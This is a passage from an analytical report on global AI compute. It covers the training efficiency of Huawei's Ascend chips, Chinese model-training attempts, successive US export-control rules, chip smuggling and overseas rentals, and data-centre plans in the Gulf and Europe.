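Making a program run is much easier than making it run fast. In *SLAI T-Rex*, an open-source recipe for training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 910Cs reached only 11.7% utilisation, compared with 30–50% for typical large runs. Ordinary matrix multiplications kept the chip's matrix units about 85% to 95% busy, but the newer parts of the model ran much less efficiently. One of these is sparse attention, in which the model uses only the most relevant earlier tokens. A single kernel for training it took 17% of the computing time, but the chip's arithmetic units were working for less than a tenth of that time. Each training step also launched over 200,000 kernels. Most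 finished within 20 microseconds, so short that the overhead of starting a kernel and moving its data to and from memory becomes significant.

The researchers changed how they split the model, moved some data to the servers' ordinary memory, and merged many small kernels into larger ones. They also built an AI agent, AuraKernel, that repeatedly rewrites a kernel, checks that it still gives correct results, and times it on the chip. Together these changes raised utilisation to 34.2%, nearly three times the original figure.

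Huawei's Pangu team had a similar experience in pre-training. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that optimisation raised utilisation from 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips to 30.0% on about 6,000. The reported throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, which matches the 2.4-fold increase expected from 1.5 times as many chips at 1.6 times the utilisation.

So good engineering can bring an Ascend cluster's utilisation to the lower end of the normal range. But much of this work is specific to one model design, and some is needed only because of Huawei's hardware. For example, *SLAI T-Rex* rejected a scheduling method related to one DeepSeek used on Nvidia chips, partly because it needed more memory than the Ascend chips had. Utilisation figures also usually leave out time lost to failures and restarts.

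Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA but sees a way for it to catch up. As export controls push more work onto Ascend chips, Chinese laboratories will find more of CANN's weaknesses, and Huawei can fix them. Agents such as AuraKernel could speed this up, because a large collection of hand-tuned kernels is less of an advantage if software can write good ones quickly.

### Attempts to train on Chinese chips

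News reports often say that a company "trained" a model on Huawei chips without specifying the stage. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens, is the hardest because the whole cluster must stay synchronized for weeks. Post-training refines the resulting model and needs less compute. Much of that work is generating and grading answers, which separate groups of chips can do independently. Running the finished model is easier still.

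| Model | Parameters | Chips | Stage | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | Not published | Ascend, number not published | Training | Failed; DeepSeek went back to Nvidia | Anonymous sources |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascends | All stages | Completed at 30.0% utilisation | Huawei's technical paper |
| Zhipu's GLM-Image, 2026 | About 16 billion | Ascend, number not published | All stages | Completed | Company statement |
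| DeepSeek V4, 2026 | 1.6 trillion (Pro version) | Ascend, number not published | Unspecified part of training | Completed | Press report |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, retrained in Shenzhen, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | About 1,000 910Cs | Post-training | Completed at 34.2% utilisation | Technical report |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Over 50,000 Chinese accelerators | All stages | Completed | Company statement; public model |

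The best-known failure is DeepSeek's R2. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) reported that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Ascend after the success of R1. The training run kept hitting technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips only for inference. Huawei had sent a team of engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run either. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentioned complaints about unstable chips, slow links and weak software. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed any of this, so it's hard to know which problem was decisive.

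Huawei had already published its Pangu results before the failure, so the failure doesn't show that the Ascend was incapable of training large models. But Huawei designed Pangu around its own chips. Its researchers simulated about 10,000 model designs and chose one that would run efficiently on those chips, while DeepSeek had to get its own design working on another company's system.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said in January 2026 that it had trained the image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips. The model is much smaller than the others. *SLAI T-Rex* lists work on Zhipu's large language model GLM-5 among studies tied to Nvidia's or Google's hardware, so GLM-Image is weak evidence of how Zhipu trains its largest models.

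Huawei's role in training DeepSeek's V4 is also unclear. Reuters reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training, but Cunningham points out that Huawei never specified the stage. The Shenzhen project covered only post-training. The figure of 1,000 chips in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) comes from a local government announcement, which probably describes the same work as *SLAI T-Rex*.

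The most important case is LongCat-2.0, whose pre-training run is by far the largest reported on Chinese chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released the model on 30 June 2026. The company called it the first model of its size trained from start to finish on a 50,000-chip domestic cluster, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. Meituan's documentation, *LongCat-2.0*, states that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

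Meituan hasn't named the chip. Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, notes that the company doesn't call the chips Chinese in its launch post and says only that they have much less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concludes that they can't be 910Cs, which have 128 gigabytes, and suggests the older 910B. But a 910C consists of two dies with 64 gigabytes each, and software can treat each die as a separate device, as *SLAI T-Rex* does.

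Two other details fit the 910C. Meituan connected its chips in pods of up to 48 machines, the number of servers in a CloudMatrix 384. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026) reports that Meituan's acknowledgements mention Huawei's communication library. If the chips are 910Cs and Meituan counted dies, the cluster had about 25,000 chips, not 50,000.

The size of the run can be worked out from Meituan's figures. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and LongCat uses about 48 billion of its parameters at a time:

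6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

This is about a month's work for 10,000 H100s, but Meituan took over a month with at least five times as many devices. Meituan gives the total only as "millions" of accelerator-days. If that means 2 million, each device averaged about 58 trillion operations per second, or 15% of the rated speed of a 910C die. This average includes time lost to failures, and the formula leaves out some of the work, so utilisation while the cluster was running was probably higher. Cunningham gets a slightly lower total of 1.7 million accelerator-days, but assumes 30% utilisation based on Huawei's Pangu result.

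Meituan hasn't published the measured utilisation, the exact duration or the number of failures, and nobody outside the company has checked the run. Still, the figures it has published are consistent with one another, and anyone can download the model. A Chinese company can probably now complete a run of 10^25 operations on Chinese chips, but with a considerable loss of efficiency.

### DeepSeek's plans and the size of a frontier run

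In July 2026 a transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors leaked online. Bloomberg had not verified it (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek then paused its fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments, which suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei chips and expected CUDA's advantage to erode. Liang said that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek and compared them to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports the same ratio, with about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s needed to train a model on the scale of today's largest.

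A ratio of four to one is about right for inference but too low for training. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does about 3 times as much inference as a 950DT but 8 to 10 times as much training. Its rated speed at FP8 is only 5 times as high, so the training estimate assumes that Nvidia's chips also do 1.6 to 2 times as much useful work for a given rated speed. That is plausible if Ascend clusters run at about 30% utilisation and also lose more time to failures, but no published test compares the two directly. At Cunningham's training ratio, Liang's largest run would need 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends.

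DeepSeek's planned purchase fits this division between training and inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a plan to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a new data centre. The cluster would have about 82,000 H100e, roughly what Huawei's Horinger campus has running now. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that DeepSeek wants the chips to run its models. One source said DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training. Delivery could take more than a year because Huawei can't make enough of the chips.

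DeepSeek's choice of chips is probably the best evidence of what its engineers think of the Ascend. They trust it enough to plan a very large inference cluster around it, but reportedly still rely on Nvidia for their most important training runs. This may be partly practical, because a laboratory that already has a working training system on Nvidia chips has little reason to risk its next model on a different system.

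Smaller runs look more feasible. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, in about 49 days. The run would use about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice as many as LongCat. It would take 90 days with 27,000 chips and 30 days with 81,000. All three combinations come to about 2.4 million chip-days, so Cunningham assumes that larger clusters are as efficient as smaller ones. In practice, the largest cluster would lose more time to communication and failures. Cunningham's range for 50,000 chips is 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s would take about 5 days.

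The final run may also use only a fifth of a model's total compute, since developers run many experiments first. Cunningham therefore thinks a whole project of this size would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. He concludes that China is close to being able to develop such models without Nvidia, though considerably less efficiently. Epoch AI is more cautious, and says there are too few results from real workloads to assume that better systems make up for weaker chips.

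The two views differ less on chip supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. A project like Kimi K3 would take between a sixth and a third of them, which is expensive but possible. A run on the scale Liang described would take more than the whole year's production, even if the network and software worked well.

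## How Chinese developers reach foreign chips

Chinese developers use far more compute than their country makes. They buy some foreign chips legally, get others from smugglers, and rent more in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that they had access to 4.6 million H100e, about five times what Huawei will make this year. It forecast 8.8 million for 2027. American-designed chips would supply about 65% of the 2027 total, according to ServerNews, which relays a South China Morning Post report on the study.

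The 4.6 million figure is compatible with the much smaller ownership figures. Chinese companies had about 1 million H100e on record at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips (660,000), the Institute's estimate of rented chips (1 million) and Huawei's output for 2026 (880,000) brings the total to about 3.5 million. Other Chinese chip designers, Nvidia's legal sales in 2026 and further smuggling could plausibly supply the rest.

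### What each export rule measured

The United States has changed its export controls on AI chips several times, and Nvidia has twice responded by designing chips that fall just below the new limit.

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, as McGuire recounts. The rule applied only to chips that reached both a threshold for arithmetic speed and one for the speed of links to other chips (600 GB/s, counting both directions). Nvidia avoided the rule by cutting the links of the A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, with the same arithmetic speed for AI work as the originals. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 H800s.

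A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule. The new version dropped the link test and relied on total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = rated speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, which cancels out the higher speeds that chips reach with less precise numbers. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at both FP16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8). The main export-control threshold was 4,800, which the A800 and H800 both exceeded. Chips with a high TPP for their die area faced lower thresholds, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips to get around the limit.

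Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just below the 2,400 at which one of the lower tiers began. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it poor for training. But the rule didn't cover memory, and the H20's bandwidth of 4 TB/s, higher than the H100's 3.35 TB/s, makes it good for decode.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too, and for any chip with similar memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

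| Date | What the rule tested | Main chips or uses it let through |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic speed and link speed together | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | TPP, and TPP for a given die area | H20 |
| April 2025 | Memory and link bandwidth as well | No comparable Nvidia chip |
| July 2025 | The same, but with licences available | H20 |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, with a licence | H200, AMD's MI325X |
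| November 2026 | Compute that a data centre supplies to Chinese companies | Small rentals, recommendation systems |

### The H200 licences

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials previously reviewed license applications for such chips with a presumption of denial, but now review them case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

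The H200 is well within the limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900, and Nvidia's B300 is far over it, at about 54,000. The H200 still has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed, and McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for export to China.

The rule required exporters to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones or take foundry capacity away from them. China could receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers. Buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The chips therefore passed through the United States, where the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China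 after Huang's exit* (2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, with roughly as much compute as Huawei has running at Horinger.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more, but gave no reason. Nvidia still had American approval (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), but left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. As of December 2026, the January policy appears to remain in force, so Washington can still license H200 sales, but Nvidia isn't making any.

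### China's discouragement of Nvidia purchases

Chinese officials have also limited purchases of Nvidia chips. Soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and urged companies to avoid it. The newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a November 2026 New York Times report that Beijing had been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

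McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips, because Chinese companies needed any they could find. Washington approved the H200 that month, which fits this explanation. But Beijing kept up the pressure against foreign chips after the better ones became available, so it probably also wants to secure customers for Huawei and other Chinese designers.

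In the short run, that policy leaves Chinese developers with less compute. Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it can't replace most of the blocked imports. Whether the lost imports eventually help China's own chip industry depends on how quickly that industry can expand.

### Three million H200s against a year of Huawei output

McGuire also calculated what would happen if Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the comparison with Huawei's output is simple:

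3,000,000 H100e ÷ 880,000 H100e per year ≈ 3.4 years

Three million H200s would add as much compute as Huawei could make in about 3.4 years at its 2026 rate, and would raise the total available to Chinese developers by about 65%. McGuire concluded that China could not make that much compute in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. In Epoch AI's later model, which is less favourable to Huawei, the company would still make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM.

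The H200s would also have about 3.7 times the combined memory bandwidth of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Their advantage would probably be larger in training. If the H200s ran at 40% utilisation and the Ascends at 30%, the computing power ratio would rise from 3.4 to 4.5.

Sales on this scale were unlikely under the January rule, which appeared after McGuire's analysis. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s for use in the United States, the rule's 50% cap would have allowed only 2 million for China. The real limit was much lower, because many were H100s and many went to other countries.

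Actual sales were even lower. If Nvidia had sold 80,000 chips every quarter, China would have gained about 320,000 H100e in a year. That would have been a useful addition, equal to a little over a third of Huawei's output, but far less than three million.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling often starts with a legal sale. A company outside China openly buys chips or servers, which later reach a Chinese buyer without the licence that American rules require. In its April 2026 study *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

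The range is so wide because nobody can count these chips directly. The top is 2.4 times the median, and the median is 2.3 times the bottom. Similar ratios above and below the median are typical of calculations that multiply several uncertain quantities, because the errors compound.

At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute, which implies about 1.3 million H100e from other sources. If that figure is right, the smuggled share could be as low as 18% or as high as 55%. This range is wide enough to affect any estimate of the gap between the two countries, but China would still be far behind the United States even at the highest estimate of smuggling.

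Trade records offer a partial check on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute. Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025 differ by $3.2 billion. Smugglers have good reason to hide the destination from the exporting country, but less reason to hide the shipment from Chinese customs, which doesn't enforce American rules. At an assumed $40,000 each, including a share of the server, $3.2 billion would buy about 80,000 H100e. That is about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate, so the records can support the existence of one smuggling route but not the total.

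Such a mismatch can also arise without smuggling. Customs offices usually record imports by country of origin. If a factory in Malaysia makes a server and ships it to China through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Epoch AI therefore says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling.

The most prominent current case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

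Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Outsiders often can't tell whether a chip sold to a company like Megaspeed stayed in its data centre, which makes it harder to estimate how many chips Chinese developers get by each route. The routes also partly replace one another. Renting became more popular after the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, according to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information.

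### Renting chips abroad

When a Chinese company rents chips, the hardware stays where it is. An operator in Malaysia, for example, buys Nvidia servers and leases them to a developer in Beijing, whose engineers send programs and training data over the internet. The distance makes little difference to training because the heavy data traffic is between chips inside the data centre. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send back a finished model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 43 minutes.

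Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed exporters to sell advanced chips to a foreign operator that rented them to a company headquartered in China. Selling the chips directly to that company had required a licence since November 2023, even if they were going to a subsidiary in another country.

The ownership rule was unclear for about a year. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved it into a new worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce that system. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this announcement created an opening for exports to Chinese companies abroad, but that it is unclear how many chips were exported this way.

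The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the older requirement still applied. It did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers had remote access to about 1 million H100e in 2026, which is more than Huawei will make that year. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented chips would grow from 22% to 32% of the compute available to Chinese developers and would supply about 43% of the increase in that compute. The forecast dates from October, before Washington changed the rules, so it describes roughly what would have happened without the change.

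ByteDance probably gains the most from renting. It needs large data centres abroad anyway to serve TikTok's users outside China, and it has the revenue to sign long leases. The Institute's figures are national totals, so this is an inference from ByteDance's business.

Smaller laboratories may depend even more on renting, relative to their size. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, according to The Information, and this access was vital for training Kimi K3.

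### What Washington changed in November 2026

The Commerce Department released its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule. The week before, the Treasury secretary had said publicly that Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed.

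The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide significant compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million.

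That is a low threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 per B300 ≈ 220 B300s

A cluster of 220 GB300s fills about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At the speed Cunningham assumes, it would need about three years to pre-train a model like Kimi K3. A data centre below the threshold can still run experiments or serve a modest number of users, but is of little use for training a frontier model. To keep 1 million rented H100e below the threshold, Chinese companies would have to spread them over at least 1,300 separate data centres.

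According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies collectively to "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance workloads as one system. Operators therefore can't avoid the rule simply by dividing the work among connected sites. A data centre also needs a licence if it bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold.

The rule controls the use of the chips instead of the rental service, by making the licence depend on what a data centre will do with them. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access, and the House has passed his bill to extend the controls to it. The new rule does not need that change in the law. Morrison Foerster expects some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements to be open to dispute.

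Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy more American chips, but weaker for one that already has all it needs.

How much compute Chinese developers lose will also depend on how many licences the government grants. Officials will review applications case by case, not with a presumption of denial.

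Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt. This probably helps ByteDance, which can keep using advanced chips abroad to run TikTok's recommendations. But the same GPUs can train language models, so preventing misuse of the exemption depends on checking what customers run on them.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, so this requirement targets smuggling as well as renting. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed, which should let American cloud providers keep expanding there.

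Another part tightens the checks that foundries and packaging firms must carry out before supplying chip designers in restricted countries. Huawei had exploited a weakness in similar checks when it obtained TSMC wafers through Sophgo.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the United States released its data-center chip rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

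The first effects appeared before the 90 days were up. Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information. Bloomberg reported on 25 November that lenders had slowed or paused financing for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays reports that four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or a lack of lenders, though reportedly no deal had collapsed.

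If those loans were spent entirely on B300s at $40,000 each, they would buy 195,000 chips, or about 490,000 H100e. Buildings, power and network equipment would take a large part of the money, so the loans alone would pay for fewer. Still, the delayed projects could account for a noticeable part of the 1.8 million H100e that the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to add by renting before the end of 2027.

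## Compute in countries that buy their AI chips

According to Epoch AI's import data, about 18% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. None of these countries has a competitive AI chip industry, although some supply the American one, as South Korea does with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the Netherlands with lithography machines. Many can buy the same Nvidia chips as American companies, but their developers lack enough money, electricity or import licences, or the right to use data centres that foreign companies run there.

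### Money, electricity and import licences

The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). No government programme spends nearly as much. Cheap land and labour give a country little cost advantage, because servers and chips make up 70% to 80% of the cost of an AI data centre and their price is similar everywhere.

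Electricity is often harder to get than money. New data centres can wait up to 10 years for a grid connection in the Netherlands, up to 7 in Germany and more than 5 in Japan's Kanto region, which includes Tokyo. In Malaysia and Italy the wait is under 3 years. The wait in Northern Virginia is as long as in Germany, but American developers can build in Texas instead or burn gas on site, which can save a year or more. On-site gas costs more than grid power and is hard to scale to a gigawatt, so most operators use it only until they get a grid connection.

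Licence requirements matter most in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. According to Morrison Foerster, the American rule of November 2026 restored them for three groups of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Most EU members, Japan and South Korea are outside these groups. In Malaysia, local companies need a licence to build their own clusters but American companies are exempt, which favours foreign-owned data centres over local ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

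### Carnegie's comparison of ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In their model, a large cloud company pays for it from its own cash flow, fills it with Nvidia GB200s and runs it for twelve years. In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion over its life. They then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
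|---|---|
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

At full capacity the site earns nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue because the site still earns most of that income later.

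The time from project approval to first operation averages 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first by site value, with a site there worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, which ranks second. Finland, Canada and India take the next three places, and Germany is last.

Speed probably explains only part of the UAE's lead. In the model, opening two months earlier is worth only about 1.2%, so taxes or running costs must account for the rest. But GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that total costs were similar in the two countries, though it didn't count differences in how long very large sites take to connect to the grid. The UAE's lead is small in any case, since a 5% rise in revenue would add 8.5% to the value of a site.

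The ranking also leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, during which an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war, with a six-month delay and higher building and insurance costs, would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States. A long war, with a one-year delay, would put it 7.8% behind, in sixth place.

The conclusions are tentative because many of the real figures are secret. The model is also built around a large cloud company's choice of site, so it can help predict where American companies will build, but not how much compute local developers will be able to use.

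### Who controls a data centre in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster G42 is building for OpenAI. Its first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

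If OpenAI leases all of that first phase, the compute will be in the UAE, and import statistics will count it there. But OpenAI will decide which jobs the chips run and keep any model it trains on them. An Emirati laboratory would need OpenAI's agreement to use the chips, like a laboratory anywhere else.

The UAE benefits from hosting the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host government can tax the operator, inspect the site, set rules on where data stays and require local partners. They also argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute gives a country leverage if it can credibly threaten to take that compute offline. Doing so would stop someone else's work but wouldn't give the host a model. A government that seized the chips would still need engineers, software and, before long, newer chips from the same American suppliers.

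Ownership and location often differ in the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country's companies hold and which ones take place on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

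A developer doesn't have to own chips to control them either. OpenAI rents almost all of its compute, and a French or Japanese developer could rent chips in Texas and train a model on them. The developer needs a contract that guarantees enough chips for long enough, and a government that won't block it. The UAE would control any part of the campus that G42 kept for its own models, within the terms of the American licences.

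### How large the Gulf plans are

A gigawatt can power nearly 480,000 current Blackwell chips. If they were all B300s, they would provide about 1.2 million H100e, roughly as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million.

| Site or plan | Planned size | Compared with Colossus 2 today |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 0.2 GW | About a fifth |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | About the same |
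| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | About 5 times |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia, all sites | Over 6 GW | Over 6 times |
| Largest announced sites in India and South Korea | 3 GW each | About 3 times each |
| Seven EU gigafactories | About €30 billion | At most 1.5 times in total |

The large multiples are for sites that don't exist yet. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, already had more than 200 megawatts in December 2025, so Abu Dhabi's first phase is about a year behind it. American sites will also keep growing while Gulf countries build the rest.

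Chip imports should not be the main limit on compute in Abu Dhabi if Washington keeps to the 2025 agreement. The agreement provides for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, enough to fill about a gigawatt of data center capacity annually, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) by the Washington think tank CNAS. If all were B300s, they would add 1.25 million H100e a year, more than Huawei's output in 2026. Electricity may be harder to supply. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

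In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity and says the work is on schedule despite the war. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At $40,000 per chip, that would buy at most 62,500 B300s, which would use about 130 megawatts, or 2% of the planned capacity. To complete the plan, Humain will need far more money or tenants that bring their own chips.

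Gulf investors are also putting money into American developers. Regional funds were reportedly discussing a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A stake in OpenAI would give them a share of its profits but no right to use its chips.

### Europe's gigafactories and the projection to 2031

The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, 5% was about 1 million H100e, slightly less than Colossus 2 has now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less compute than Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

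The EU's main response is to build AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres with public support. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later it had delayed the formal call for proposals and nobody had started building. In November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

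That is about $35 billion, or 5% of what the biggest American companies are spending this year. Three-quarters of it would buy about 650,000 B300s at $40,000 each, or 1.6 million H100e. Each gigafactory would have around 94,000 chips, about a fifth of Colossus 2. These are upper limits because servers and network equipment also cost money, but newer chips may offer more compute for the price by the time the sites open.

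Most of Europe's growth will have to come from private projects. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, adds up the capacity of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. It projects about 2 gigawatts in Europe at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031. France would have 37% of the total, and Norway and Germany 9% each.

Even this tenfold growth would barely change Europe's share of world capacity by 2031. The share would rise from about 5% now to 8% in 2028, then fall back to slightly above 5% in 2031. World capacity would grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Europe 2031 assumes that a shortage of EUV machines slows the growth of world capacity from about 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. It also assumes that developers complete most of the European projects they have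 announced and that European policy stays as ambitious as it is now.

The projected peak of 8% in 2028 looks optimistic. On this path the world would have well over 100 gigawatts by then, so Europe would need at least 8 gigawatts, four times as much as at the end of 2026. Sites take two to three and a half years to build, so most of them would already need to have approval and a source of power. Europe 2031 acknowledges that some announced projects may never happen, but its list also leaves out unannounced projects.

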